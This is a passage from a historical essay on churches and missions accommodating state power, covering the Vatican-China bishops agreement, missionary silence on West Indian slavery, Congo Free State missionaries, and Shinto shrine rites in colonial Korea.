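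The Vatican made other concessions. Pope Francis recognised seven living bishops who had been ordained without papal approval. One of them, Zhan Silu, took over the diocese of Mindong in Fujian, and the Vatican asked its underground bishop, Guo Xijin, to become his assistant. The Vatican has also generally redrawn diocesan boundaries to match the government's, according to Kathpress' *Neuer Bischof in China von Papst und Peking anerkannt*.

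In return, the pope gained a formal role in choosing China's official bishops, and for the first time in decades all of them were in communion with Rome. The two sides appointed about ten bishops in the first six years. In July 2026 Joseph Chang Yanfeng became bishop of Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, filling a post vacant for 20 years (Shi, 2026, *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy*). Chongqing received an archbishop in September.

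Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, defends the agreement as a start. In November 2026 he said that the Vatican should continue "seeking to perfect what is imperfect", according to Limbu (2026), in *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo's approval of China bishop appointments*. Parolin also confirmed that Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, had agreed to the bishop appointments in China. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, a Vatican official, argued that religious diplomacy keeps channels open where politics has closed them (Kathpress' *Jesuit Spadaro zieht positive Bilanz zum China-Abkommen des Vatikans*). A priest in China called the agreement a "realistic response" in an article covered by Catholic Culture's *Chinese priest sees Sino-Vatican agreement as 'realistic response'*.

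Defenders can also use the replacement argument. Beijing ordained bishops without the pope's approval before 2018 and could do so again, which might divide the Church for generations. The 20-year vacancy in Chifeng suggests that the government does not always hurry to fill a post on its own. But about eight of those years came after the agreement, so the Vatican's cooperation did not bring a quick appointment either.

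Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, called the 2018 agreement "an incredible betrayal" shortly before it was signed. He objects that a papal veto is worth little if the government controls which names reach the pope. He also thinks the Vatican abandoned underground Catholics who had suffered for their loyalty to it. Because the text is secret, these Catholics cannot check what the Vatican promised on their behalf.

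### Appointments without the pope

Beijing has several times acted first and left the Vatican to respond. In November 2022 officials installed John Peng Weizhao as an assistant bishop of Jiangxi, a diocese the Vatican does not recognise. The Vatican publicly expressed surprise and regret. In April 2023 the authorities moved Bishop Shen Bin to Shanghai without Pope Francis's agreement. Francis approved the move three months later, saying it was for the good of the diocese. In April 2025, between Francis's death and Leo's election, Chinese Church bodies chose candidates for Shanghai and Xinxiang, both of whom Leo later approved.

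Francis and Leo may have judged each time that rejecting Beijing's candidate for bishop would hurt local Catholics more than accepting him. But each approval gave Beijing more reason to expect the next one. The Vatican's alternative to the agreement is poor, because leaving could mean a return to bishops ordained without Rome's approval, and Beijing knows this.

The agreement has not ended the detention of clergy either. Police have repeatedly held Peter Shao Zhumin, whom the Vatican recognises as bishop of Wenzhou, because he will not join the official church structure. James Su Zhimin, the underground bishop of Baoding, disappeared into custody in 1997. Such detentions began long before the agreement, but it has not given the Vatican enough influence to stop them.

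In 2019 the Vatican issued guidance for priests whom the government requires to register. The forms often include a statement accepting the "independence" of the Church in China. Priests may sign if they add that they remain faithful to Catholic doctrine, and the Vatican asked the authorities not to pressure those who refuse. The guidance is gentler than Tournon's threat of excommunication, but officials can still punish a priest for following his conscience.

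Kangxi's certificate also gave the state some control, since he decided who could preach and which Christian practice they had to follow. But its main religious requirement was that missionaries tolerate what Chinese families already did. The 2018 agreement concerns who runs the Church. A bishop appoints priests, supervises their training and decides what to say when officials close a church, so a government that helps choose him gains influence over all three.

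Defenders of the 2018 agreement can fairly say that the Church has shared the choice of bishops before. Catholic kings in Europe had similar powers for centuries, and the kings of Portugal claimed the right to control missions in Asia. But those kings professed the faith, while the Chinese Communist Party is officially atheist and requires religions to accept its leadership.

The value of the pope's veto depends on whether he can use it. Outsiders do not know if Francis or Leo ever rejected a candidate in private, but since 2018 they have publicly accepted even men whom Beijing had chosen without them. Catholics in Chifeng can take papal approval as assurance that their bishop is in communion with Rome, but they can infer much less from it about whether the pope would have preferred someone else.

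## Missionary silence about slavery in the British West Indies

In the sugar colonies of the British Caribbean, planters could keep missionaries away from almost everyone they had come to convert. A missionary needed the governor's permission to preach, somebody's land for a chapel, and the goodwill of each manager whose slaves wanted to attend. In early 1823 John Smith and a colleague had permission from an owner's agent to preach on an estate outside Georgetown, Demerara's capital, but the new manager turned them away because he thought religion made slaves "lazy & rebellious".

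Missionary societies tried to reassure such men by promising silence. The Methodist missionary committee told its agents that their only business was the slaves' moral and religious improvement, and that they must not interfere with the slaves' civil condition in public or in private. The Baptist Missionary Society also told its missionaries to keep out of politics. The London Missionary Society went further and expected Smith to argue the owners' case to the slaves. In the instructions printed in Hansard, it told him to "enforce upon them the necessity" of being subject to their masters, and predicted that his preaching would make severe discipline unnecessary.

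Colonial governors answered to London, which limited the planters' power. When an earlier governor of Demerara, Henry Bentinck, banned slaves from meeting after dark, Smith's predecessor John Wray sailed to England and appealed to the government. In October 1811 Lord Liverpool, the minister for the colonies, wrote to Bentinck about slaves' attendance at chapel. Missionaries in the West Indies could therefore appeal to London instead of accepting a governor's terms or leaving, though an appeal could take months.

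### Slaveholding missions and a shortened Bible

Some missions owned slaves. In 1710 the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, a Church of England body, inherited two sugar plantations in Barbados from Christopher Codrington, who wanted them to pay for a college. His will required the estates to keep at least 300 slaves, so the Society could not accept the gift on his terms without owning slaves.

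A board headed by the archbishop of Canterbury oversaw the plantation managers, who for nearly a decade branded people on the chest with the word "Society". Four in ten of the slaves the managers bought in 1740 reportedly died within three years. Codrington had also set aside money to educate the island's slaves, but other planters objected and largely blocked the plan. When the college opened in 1745, it took only white boys.

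In the Society's 1783 anniversary sermon, Beilby Porteus, the bishop of Chester, called for better treatment of slaves in Barbados. By 1826 food, housing and working conditions on the estates had improved, and there was a small hospital. These changes came after more than a century of ownership, though a defender could argue that a private owner might not have made them. The Society gave up its slaves only when Parliament abolished slavery. The government then paid £8,823 in compensation for 411 people, about £21 each, and the money went to the college.

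The Moravians, a Protestant church with German roots, also owned slaves. Absentee planters invited them to Jamaica in 1754, and the missionaries there supported themselves partly from an estate worked by people they owned and were trying to convert.

In 1807 the Society for the Conversion of Negro Slaves published a shortened Bible in London for use in the West Indies. It is now usually called the Slave Bible. The editors cut about 90% of the Old Testament and half of the New, including the Israelites' escape from Egypt, the Psalms and the Book of Revelation. They also removed a law that punished kidnapping with death, another that forbade returning a runaway slave to his master, and Paul's statement that in Christ "there is neither bond nor free". They kept Paul's instruction to servants to obey their masters.

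Only three copies of this edition are known, so it is better evidence of what its publishers were willing to cut than of what most slaves heard. Smith used a full Bible and often preached on the Psalms, but he still chose his passages with care. In early 1819 he was preaching through the First Letter of Peter almost verse by verse, but skipped from verse 12 of the second chapter to verse 17. The verses he left out tell Christians to submit to kings and governors, but also describe them as free. He noted the omission without explaining it.

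### What Smith reported and what he kept to himself

Smith's journal, transcribed on the website vc.id.au, shows how closely the planters watched him. On 6 March 1817, Governor Murray gave him permission to preach and told him to buy a licence. Twelve days later, a carpenter warned him that managers were coming to the chapel in disguise to find out whether he preached differently on weekdays and made slaves dissatisfied.

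Murray had also threatened to banish Smith for teaching slaves. Yet in March 1819 Smith urged his congregation to learn to read the Scriptures, and in January 1823 he opened a Sunday school where about 16 children had reading lessons. Whether Murray had stopped enforcing his threat or Smith was defying it, Smith used his access to regain some of what he had given up to get it.

Smith was more cautious about the planters' treatment of their slaves. At the end of January 1819 he heard that Murray was angry with him for telling his directors in London that planters made slaves work on Sundays, which was illegal. Three days later the Fiscal, the colony's chief law officer, demanded that he name a planter and prove the charge. When they met, the Fiscal admitted that he already knew about the Sunday work and had fined one planter twice for it. Smith would not name anyone. He wrote in his journal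 that he had only wanted to explain why the size of his congregation varied.

The same journal lists work that planters considered necessary on a Sunday, including cleaning sugar boilers, packing sugar and loading ships. Several estates had run out of plantains, the slaves' main food. For many weeks their slaves walked seven or eight miles every Sunday to collect the week's allowance, then carried about 56 pounds of it home. The planters didn't count this as work, because the slaves were fetching their own food.

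Smith was stricter with his own members than with the planters who forced them to work on Sundays, whom he did not name. That January he kept seven members from taking communion because they had missed services to work on their own plots, and in March he did the same to four who had gone to market. People who worked for an owner all week had little other time to grow or sell food.

On 19 March a member named Bristol told Smith that a manager had ordered 50 lashes for Bristol's wife, Rachel, because she had carried her sick baby into the field. Two days later Smith wrote that he wished slaves would not tell him such things, "as it is not my business to interfere", and that he had to respond with "apparent indifference". He had noticed so much discontent that "open rebellion" would not surprise him. He thought it was his duty to warn the colony's rulers, but he was afraid that they would again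 try to silence him by demanding a name. By punishing a minor report, Murray and the Fiscal had discouraged him from warning them of rebellion, the danger planters feared most, four years before it happened.

### The rising of August 1823

In May 1823 Murray sent the planters a circular with an extract from Liverpool's letter of 1811 and a commentary on it. Smith wrote in his journal that the commentary was meant to persuade planters to stop slaves from attending Sunday services without a pass and to send overseers to judge the preaching. One estate with 176 slaves gave out 12 passes each Sunday, which Smith thought was about average. Several owners ignored the circular, and the noon services still overflowed. A slave named Isaac asked Smith whether the new rule banned evening meetings to learn the catechism on his own estate. Smith told him it did not, but advised him to give up the meetings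 to avoid punishment.

On 15 July a manager told Smith that he would lock women up without food when they were late with their work if he could no longer flog them. Smith afterwards confided to his journal that the harshness of slavery could never be reduced and that "The system must be abolished." He continued to preach as before.

The manager was worried about reforms that the British government had ordered. In a speech printed in Hansard's *Motion respecting the trial*, the lawyer and politician Henry Brougham said the orders had reached Demerara on 7 July. Officials had still not announced them six weeks later. Domestic slaves heard that something had arrived and told those in the fields, many of whom concluded that the king had freed them.

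Quamina, a deacon in Smith's church, asked him about this on 24 July. Smith said that the government probably wanted to make rules for the slaves' benefit but not to free them, and recorded that this answer "scarcely satisfied him". Aspects of History's *The Demerara Uprising* describes Quamina and his son, Jack Gladstone, agreeing to wait to see whether the governor would act. When he did not, Jack led the rising on 18 August.

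Between 9,000 and 12,000 slaves took part. They locked up white people on the plantations but, according to the London Missionary Society's petition to Parliament, did not deliberately kill any. BlackPast's *Demerara Rebellion of 1823* describes their aim as better treatment, not an end to slavery. That may have been true of some, but Quamina's question in July and the rumours Brougham described were about freedom. Troops crushed the rising within days and killed between 200 and 500 people. The authorities later executed another 27 and left their bodies on display for months.

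Stabroek News' *Jack Gladstone* concludes that Smith did not know about the rising in advance and did his best to stop it. Soldiers arrested him on 21 August and seized his papers. Brougham said they moved him to a cell where he could see stagnant water through gaps in the floorboards. His court martial began in October. It refused to let a lawyer speak for him and heard evidence from enslaved prisoners who, in the Society's view, hoped to save their own lives. Officials also made his private writings about slavery public, so keeping those opinions out of his sermons did not protect him.

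The court sentenced Smith to death but recommended mercy. The British government changed the sentence to banishment. He already had tuberculosis, and he died in prison on 6 February 1824, before the news arrived.

### The reaction in Britain and Barbados

The London Missionary Society asked Parliament to overturn the verdict. The MP who presented its petition said the Society wanted to keep the case separate from any question of laws for the colonies, and sought only the safety and liberty of its missionaries. Keeping quiet about slavery had failed to save Smith, but the Society continued to do so. A more general attack on slavery might have put its other stations at risk.

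Others were less restrained. Brougham told the House of Commons in June 1824 that the case had aroused intense interest in every class, and mentioned numerous petitions. His motion, also in Hansard, called on the House to express "serious alarm and deep sorrow" at the violation of law and justice, but it failed. A religious society that disagreed with much of the missionaries' theology thanked Brougham and others who had spoken for Smith, in a resolution reproduced by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition. But Brougham's speech was about an unlawful trial, and he still believed that sudden freedom would be "a curse, and not a blessing" to the slaves.

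Argonauts of the Eastern Atlantic's *Chapter 18* describes how some colonists in Demerara tried to exclude missionaries altogether and seize their chapels for the established church. In Barbados, rioters had already destroyed the chapel of the Methodist missionary William Shrewsbury and driven him from the island. A pamphlet catalogued in Royal Museums Greenwich's *'Negro' slavery* dates the riot to 19 and 20 October 1823, two months after the Demerara rising. In June 1825 the Commons condemned the riot as a "scandalous and daring violation of the law".

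Smith and Shrewsbury belonged to different missionary societies, both of which had ordered silence about slavery. Silence may have helped each man to start work, but in a crisis colonists treated them as enemies anyway. The colonists could not know what a missionary said in private, or how his congregation understood his sermons. Some also objected to ordinary church work. In 1819 an owner complained that by performing marriages for slaves, Smith was teaching them that their masters had no right to separate them.

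### Jamaica and the end of Knibb's silence

William Knibb, an English Baptist, sailed to Jamaica in 1824. He hated slavery and did not always keep quiet about its abuses. When two magistrates had a slave named Sam Swiney flogged after an unjust conviction, Knibb published the details in a local newspaper. He was threatened with a libel prosecution, but his account reached the minister for the colonies in London, who dismissed both magistrates. In 1830 Knibb became minister of the Baptist church at Falmouth, on the north coast.

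Knibb was more obedient on the question of freedom. In December 1832 he debated Peter Borthwick, a speaker for the West Indian planters, at Bath. In the transcript, Knibb and Borthwick's *Colonial Slavery*, he defended himself by describing how he had tried to prevent the Jamaican rising of the previous winter. Slaves had asked him months beforehand whether freedom was coming, and he had told them it was not. When he heard that they planned to act after Christmas 1831, he sent church members to the estates to contradict the rumour, rode 22 miles that day to do the same, and told a congregation of a thousand that he was "pained to the soul".

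Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, led the rising. He told Knibb that the slaves, believing the king had freed them, had intended to stop working after Christmas unless they were paid. Tens of thousands joined, and some burned estates. Knibb insisted at Bath that no Baptist leader had taken part. Historians generally disagree, and Knibb had a strong reason to deny it because Borthwick had accused the mission of planning the revolt.

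The reprisals were severe. Knibb cited a hostile Jamaican newspaper that had counted 94 executions at Montego Bay by early February. According to his copy of the court martial's proceedings, the authorities at Falmouth shot 15 people, hanged 6 and flogged 36, some with 500 lashes. Soldiers arrested Knibb. White colonists burned about a dozen Baptist chapels, including his, and attacked Methodists too. At Bath, Knibb held up a handkerchief stained with the tar that a mob had used on Henry Bleby, a Methodist missionary.

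In 1832 Baptist slaves sent Knibb to Britain to plead for them. He toured England and Scotland and gave evidence to committees of both Houses of Parliament. He no longer hid his opinions, and asked the audience at Bath whether he should address them in "the same language that I use to obsequious slaves". He said that many people in England would have thought Sharpe deserved a monument if he had been a Polish nobleman fighting the Russians.

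Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, and it took effect in August 1834. It paid compensation to the owners and made most former slaves work for them as "apprentices". Knibb and others campaigned against apprenticeship, which ended in 1838, two years early.

### Did silence help to end slavery?

One reading is that silence was a worthwhile compromise. It got missionaries into the colonies, where they built congregations and learned what slavery was like, and Parliament later believed what they said about it. The other reading is that their silence made slavery seem compatible with Christianity for decades, while enslaved people's own actions were decisive in ending it.

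Mary Turner's *Slaves and Missionaries* (1982) gives the first reading its best support, although Turner does not credit silence itself. She argues that Jamaican mission churches helped to undermine slavery despite preaching obedience, because slaves used them to meet, gain experience as leaders and develop their own political ideas. Emilia Viotti da Costa's *Crowns of Glory, Tears of Blood* (1994) gives more weight to the slaves' own ideas of their rights and to worsening conditions on the plantations. In her account, the struggle did not begin in Smith's chapel, but the chapel gave the slaves a place to meet and a language for their demands.

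Later historians have strengthened the second reading. In *Caribbean Slave Revolts and the British Abolitionist Movement* (2006), Gelien Matthews argued that rebels influenced what abolitionists in Britain said and demanded. Katharine Gerbner's *Christian Slavery* (2018), which covers an earlier period, shows that missionaries helped build a Christian defence of slavery by assuring planters that conversion would make slaves more obedient. The London Missionary Society made the same promise in its instructions to Smith.

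The missionaries did become important witnesses. An advertisement printed with the Bath debate, for the report of the Commons committee on ending slavery, named 18 people who had given evidence, eight of them ministers. But there were other possible witnesses. In 1831 Warner and Strickland's *Negro Slavery Described by a Negro* told the life story of Ashton Warner, a man from St Vincent, and put the testimony of four ministers in an appendix. Parliament would have needed missionaries less if it had been readier to believe Black witnesses.

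The risings also show how little control the missionaries had. Sharpe told Knibb, "we kept it from you, knowing you would not approve of it". Slaves had fought their owners in Berbice in 1763, more than 30 years before the London Missionary Society existed. But the leaders in both Demerara and Jamaica belonged to churches, and Britons might have heard much less about the killings if the colonists had left the missionaries alone.

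The two readings are hard to separate because both treat access and silence as going together. Knibb's congregation and his knowledge of slavery came from access. To justify the silence, its defenders must show that he could not have gained either without staying silent. The Swiney case counts against them, because Knibb publicised an injustice, two magistrates lost their posts as a result, and he stayed in Jamaica. Wray's appeal to London also suggests that missionaries could sometimes challenge a governor and keep their place. But Smith's experience in 1819 shows that even a private report could bring threats, and an open call for abolition would have been far more dangerous than Knibb's or Wray's complaint.

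Historians could get better evidence by comparing missionaries in the same colony who differed in how openly they spoke about slavery. If the outspoken ones lost their stations much sooner, silence did help missionaries keep access. Historians could also compare districts with and without chapels to see where slaves organised, but missionaries tended to settle where owners were less hostile, which would bias the result. Statistical studies that link missions to colonial reform measure the missionaries' presence, so they cannot show the separate effect of their silence.

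Testing the charge that missionaries gave slavery religious cover requires evidence from Britain. If missionary reports made slavery look acceptable, congregations that supported missions should have been slower than similar congregations to petition against it before 1823. Letters and speeches by members of Parliament might show whether the missionaries' testimony or fear of another revolt did more to persuade them to end slavery. Historians would also have to account for the Reform Act of 1832, which changed who sat in the Commons and weakened the planters' influence there.

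On the present evidence, access helped abolition more than silence did. Knibb's knowledge became politically useful only when he shared it with people who could vote, and Smith's private conclusion that slavery must end helped nobody while it stayed in his journal. Smith's society had opened its first Demerara chapel in 1808, 26 years before the Act took effect. That is close to the limit of one generation that Margalit set for such sacrifices. The society had given Smith no date or event after which he could speak. In Jamaica, Knibb stayed silent until colonists had arrested him and burned his chapel, and by then he had little access left to protect.

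## Missions divided over one demand: the Congo Free State and colonial Korea

Nearly all the West Indian missions had promised to keep quiet about slavery, so it is hard to tell what their silence achieved. In the Congo Free State, the personal possession of King Leopold II of Belgium, missionaries made different choices under the same ruler. Foreign governments accepted Leopold's rule in 1884 and 1885 on the understanding that he would end slavery and spread Christian civilisation. At first he welcomed Protestant missionaries as well as Catholics because their presence strengthened his claim to the region (Burroughs 2022, *The redeemed life of Lena Clark*).

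The missions needed the state's permission to open stations, and they relied on river steamers to supply them. In September 1890 state officials seized the *Peace*, a steamer belonging to the Baptist Missionary Society (BMS), to carry soldiers and munitions, and armed it with a machine gun. The BMS complained to Brussels, and the seizure caused an outcry in Britain and on the Continent (M. A. Smith, *Peace and Goodwill*, 1993). The state apologised and returned the ship. In 1891 Leopold gave a royal decoration to George Grenfell, the missionary who had explored the river in the *Peace*. Leopold lost very little by returning a boat, but the missions' later complaints concerned his main source of income.

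### Grenfell and the state's commission

In the 1890s, bicycle and car tyres greatly increased demand for rubber. Leopold's state claimed all land that nobody was living on or farming, handed much of it to a few companies, and made villagers pay taxes in rubber. Fox Bourne's *Civilisation in Congoland* (1903) records that the state owned half the shares in two of the most important companies. The state was therefore the largest shareholder in companies it received complaints about.

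Company agents lived on commission, and armed men punished villages that did not deliver enough. *Missionary Diplomacy*, a history of American missionaries' dealings with their government, describes burned villages, hostages and massacres. Soldiers cut off the hands of people they had killed to prove that they had not wasted bullets, and some living people lost their hands too.

Grenfell discounted the first reports in 1890, and for years he blamed individual agents. In 1896 the governor-general toured the upper river to investigate, and two Belgians received prison sentences. Grenfell hoped this would end the violence, but as soon as the governor-general had passed one village, company soldiers cut off the hands of 20 people there who had not met their quota.

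That year Leopold appointed six missionaries, including Grenfell and three Catholics, to a Commission for the Protection of the Natives. They were to report any abuses they learned of to the administration. According to Burroughs, Leopold was responding to an exposé in *The Times* by Charles Banks, an American Baptist missionary. Grenfell therefore gained an official way to report abuses partly because another missionary had gone to the newspapers.

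The commission's members lived far from one another and from the worst of the violence. Officials could obstruct them, and the Belgian inspector spoke none of the local languages. Grenfell thought the commission was largely powerless, but he attended its meetings and raised the atrocities so persistently that the governor-general came to dislike him. It wrote some damning reports, which the government mostly ignored. In 1899 Leopold ordered his officials to collect even more rubber and allowed them to use force if gentler methods failed. The state eventually dropped the commission without telling its members.

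Unlike the Red Cross leaders in 1942, Grenfell used his access to protest. Private complaints could sometimes get an agent punished, but ending the rubber system would have cost Leopold far more than any mission was worth to him. The Protestants had also become easier to replace, because Leopold was now promoting Catholic missions as a counterweight to them.

E. D. Morel, who had left a shipping company to campaign against Leopold's rule, thought the commission was meant to deter criticism. By 1903 Grenfell and another Baptist member, Holman Bentley, agreed that it was a "blind" that made an inactive government look busy. If so, they had lent it their names for seven years. To prove that their membership made harm look acceptable, one would also have to show that the commission reassured people who might otherwise have acted, such as British ministers.

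In August 1903 Grenfell decided to return his decorations, but his letter to Leopold was mainly about land. The state had refused the BMS new sites and given a Catholic order 2,500 acres in the area the BMS wanted. On the atrocities, Grenfell told the king that he had reported every wrong he personally knew of, and that "in no case has my representation been disregarded". This is hard to reconcile with what happened to the commission's reports, unless he meant only the individual cases he had reported himself. Within weeks he met the British consul, Roger Casement, and resigned from the commission as soon as he heard what Casement had found. According to DACB's *Grenfell, George (B)*, he continued to believe in Leopold's personal good intentions until 1904.

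Regent's Park College's *Case Study 4 George Grenfell* (2025) gives 1903 as the year Grenfell gave up his medals, but Leopold never received them. Grenfell had let Alfred Baynes, the BMS secretary in London, decide whether to forward them to Leopold, because Grenfell feared that a loud protest could close the whole mission. The medals and the accompanying letter stayed in a BMS safe until 1990.

### The missionaries who published

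E. V. Sjöblom, a Swedish Baptist, worked at Ikoko, an American Baptist station in a rubber-producing region. SMVK's *Sjöblom, Edvard Vilhelm* records that he attacked the treatment of the Congolese in a Swedish Baptist newspaper in 1896 and spoke in London the next year. Sjöblom said the governor-general had refused to hear his witnesses and threatened him with a charge punishable by five years in prison. He was still a missionary at Ikoko when he died of fever in 1903.

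In the 1890s, neither private nor public complaints changed the rubber system. American Baptists had protested since the late 1880s, but newspapers in the United States would not print their accounts, and few Americans paid attention until 1904.

The Southern Presbyterians, another American mission, first complained privately. In 1899 William Sheppard, a Black American missionary, went to investigate reports of massacres. In a camp of men who collected rubber for the state, he saw 60 captive women and counted 81 severed right hands over a slow fire. His colleague William Morrison complained to local officials and then to Leopold, who dismissed the claims as inaccurate. The mission's secretary in the United States urged "utmost caution", and headquarters told Morrison to show proper deference to the authorities, according to History Ireland's *Morrison*.

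Some of the Presbyterians' reports reached the press and a British humanitarian society, but Morrison and Sheppard did not begin speaking in public until 1903, when both were on leave outside the Congo. Morrison told a London meeting that missionaries kept quiet about Leopold because "if he speaks the word we shall all have to leave tomorrow". He and Sheppard had relied mainly on private complaint for about four years, so they differed from Grenfell less in their first approach than in how soon they gave it up.

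Casement's investigation that summer depended on missionaries. He travelled on the American Baptists' steamer so that officials could not easily control what he saw, and he stayed in mission houses. At Ikoko, a Congo-born missionary named Lena Clark translated the accounts of five girls and women who had survived the violence. The British government published his report in 1904, and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association the same year. The missions' language skills and village contacts had become useful because an outside government was now willing to listen.

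The British societies were slower to speak. Burroughs found that in the 1890s the BMS and the Congo Balolo Mission refused to acknowledge the abuses. The Balolo Mission denounced them in 1903, when British opinion was already turning, and the BMS joined the campaign only in 1905. Despite the silence, one missionary, John Weeks, reported secretly to news agencies.

The Balolo Mission then lent John Harris to Morel's association full-time. Catherine Guinness describes how another member of the mission, also named Guinness, used photographs of the atrocities in a lantern show that drew thousands of people. Harris's wife, Alice, took many of the campaign's best-known pictures, and the couple gave about 600 talks in two years, according to *Congo Reform Association*.

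Leopold answered with a new Commission of Inquiry in 1904. It heard 258 statements from people born in the Congo and published a report that criticised parts of his rule, but the state withheld the testimony. Missionaries who had testified leaked their own evidence to Morel, who printed it and so preserved a record that Leopold's government was trying to suppress.

Belgium took the Congo from Leopold in 1908, partly because of international pressure to which the missionaries' evidence had contributed. Burroughs thinks that within Belgium, a critical book published in 1906 by a Belgian Jesuit, Arthur Vermeersch, mattered more than the Protestants' publicity. Leopold's defenders could accuse British and American Protestants of serving British ambitions or attacking a rival church, but they could not easily say this of a Belgian priest. Britain and the United States withheld recognition of the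 annexation to press for further reforms, and the United States gave it only in 1911.

### Did silence protect the missions?

The missionaries feared expulsion. In 1904 Aaron Sims, an American Baptist leader, still thought that joining the campaign would get his mission expelled. Joining did not lead to its expulsion, and the Southern Presbyterians also stayed, although a rubber company took them to court.

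The company sued over an article Sheppard wrote for the Presbyterians' magazine, which Morrison published. The article described forced labour and very low pay, and was much milder than Sheppard's earlier reports. In 1909 the company demanded 80,000 francs, and the court summoned the two men to a trial about 900 miles from their home. The court acquitted them that autumn, but one of their witnesses, a young man with a wife and children, died of malaria on the way home.

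The lawsuit also backfired. President Theodore Roosevelt had told campaigners that the United States could not act unless someone mistreated its citizens. Prosecuting two Americans gave the United States a reason to intervene, and the American consul got the trial postponed so that the defendants could prepare their case. Newspapers that covered the trial repeated the charges against Leopold's system.

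Staying silent did not get the missions land. The state refused sites to the BMS two years before the BMS joined the campaign, and it refused the Presbyterians during the years when they said little in public. The BMS did obtain a lease at Yalemba in 1904, partly as compensation for land the state had occupied.

These refusals do not show that speaking out was harmless, because officials may have punished all Protestants for what a few of them published. In 1897 the state ordered the BMS to leave its station at Yakusu, then withdrew the order after a protest from London. Grenfell suspected the order was partly a response to publicity about the rubber trade. If he was right, the societies that kept quiet were also punished for other people's criticism, and comparing them with the critics makes speaking out look safer than it was.

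The missions also differed in what they could see. Grenfell told his daughter in 1904 that BMS missionaries had personally witnessed only a few of the cruelties, whereas Ikoko was in a region where rubber collection had led to open fighting. American societies gave their staff more freedom to publish than British ones did. Grenfell also had more to lose than most because he was a famous explorer whom the king received in person. These circumstances don't explain why he trusted Leopold for so long, but they suggest that courage alone may not account for the missions' different records.

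The outspoken missions also made compromises. State soldiers were among the main customers for the furniture that boys and men made at Ikoko. In 1904 the mission dismissed a missionary for a sexual relationship with Lena Clark, although the two had already married, and both left the Congo. Burroughs argues that senior missionaries kept the affair quiet because Leopold's supporters might use it against the campaign. Clark still gave sworn evidence to the Commission of Inquiry, but her mission had reason to forget her work as a witness, and Casement got the credit for bringing the girls' stories to the world.

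### Shinto shrines in Korean schools

A missionary in the Congo could hide what he thought, but the government in colonial Korea demanded a visible act. Japan had annexed the country in 1910, and in the 1930s the government pressed Christian schools to take their pupils to bow at Shinto shrines. Officials said the ceremonies were patriotic, not religious. The Korea Times (2010) notes that the demand offended Korean Christians both as Christians and as Koreans.

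In 1935 the Japanese authorities forced out George McCune, the president of Union Christian College in Pyongyang, for refusing to take part in Shinto shrine ceremonies. Presbyterian missionaries in the city voted the next year to close the college and their schools, and the Southern Presbyterian mission decided to close its schools in 1937. Time reported that Charles Darby Fulton, the American who directed the Southern Presbyterians' foreign missions, ordered the closures in defiance of the Japanese government.

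The Methodists accepted the official explanation and kept their schools open. Some Presbyterians agreed with them. *Horace H. Underwood and the Shinto Shrine Rites Controversy in Colonial Korea* (2022) describes a division among missionaries of the main northern Presbyterian church in the United States. An's *No Distinction between Sacred and Secular* records that Underwood ran Chosen Christian College in Seoul from 1934 to 1941, while the government was forcing all schools to attend shrines.

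The Catholic Church settled the question from Rome. In 1932 a few students from Sophia University, a Jesuit institution in Tokyo, declined to bow at the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead. The archbishop of Tokyo asked the education ministry what the bow meant, and the ministry replied that it expressed only patriotism and loyalty. In May 1936 the Vatican's office for missions ruled that Catholics could attend on that understanding. Miyoshi calls what followed an "accommodation to nationalism" in *Shinto, Nationalism and the Catholic Church in the Early Showa Era*.

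As in its 1939 decision on the Chinese rites, Rome relied on a government's word that the practice was not religious. That answered the charge of idolatry but made the political problem harder to avoid. If bowing expressed loyalty to Japan, a Korean pupil who bowed was declaring loyalty to a foreign ruler, and so accommodating power even if the bow had no religious meaning.

Each church that complied also made refusal harder for the others. Officials could tell Presbyterians that the Vatican and the Methodists did not consider the shrine rites idolatrous. A government can similarly cite one AI company's acceptance of its terms when a rival objects to them.

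### The assembly of 1938

By 1938 the government was demanding shrine attendance from all Christians, not only from schools. The Presbyterian Church of Korea, which had its own Korean leadership, held its general assembly in Pyongyang that September. Police had pressured delegates beforehand and sat among them at the assembly. The moderator, Hong Taek-gi, asked for votes in favour of attending the shrines but never for votes against. Police stopped missionaries who tried to object. The assembly then declared that shrine attendance was a patriotic duty and did not conflict with Christian belief.

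The vote is weak evidence of what the delegates believed. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, police pressure would reduce the delegates' responsibility, and so their blame, though not necessarily to zero. But the declaration still endorsed the government's account of the shrines in the church's name, and it left members who refused to bow in conflict with their own church as well as with the police.

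Korean Christians who refused suffered far more than the missionaries had. A common estimate is that police arrested about 2,000 of them and about 50 died. Chu Ki-chol, a Presbyterian pastor in Pyongyang, died in prison in 1944. American missionaries could go home if the government expelled them, but Korean pastors had no other country to go to. Matsutani argues more generally in *Church over Nation* that foreign missions dominated Korean Christians through their wealth and colonial privileges, which included some protection from local law.

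Compliance did not satisfy the government for long. A history quoted in Far Outliers' *Cracking Down on Korean Christians, 1938-45* (2010) describes Christian collaborators who helped collect church bells for scrap metal, raised money for fighter planes, and urged young Koreans to die for the emperor. Japan was at war from 1937 and demanded more from everyone, so churches would probably have faced these later demands even if they had refused the first one.

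### What the schools gained and lost

Those who complied kept real access. Chosen Christian College continued to teach, and later became part of Yonsei University. Some Christian women cooperated because they thought it was the only way to keep educating women. But the schools gained no visible influence over the shrine policy, which became stricter while they complied. War between Japan and the United States then ended the American missionaries' work, so compliance kept them in charge for only a few more years.

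The missions that refused closed their schools, as they had expected to. They avoided leading their pupils to a shrine, but a pupil who moved to another school would have had to bow at one. Closing the schools therefore did more for the missions' consciences and the public record of their objection than for the children, who lost their teachers.

The effects of each choice are also hard to separate from the differences between the people who made it. Sung-Gun Kim, who compared three churches' responses in a thesis, attributes the split mainly to theology, mission policy and church structure. Social class may have mattered too. Christian women who cooperated tended to come from privileged families, while those who resisted tended to come from poorer ones. People with schools and positions to protect may have had more reason to accept the government's account of the shrines.

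The two Presbyterian colleges are a closer comparison, but later events make it less useful. Union Christian College closed in 1938 and reopened in Seoul only in 1954. By then Pyongyang was the capital of communist North Korea, where a Christian college could hardly have survived even if McCune had agreed to bow.

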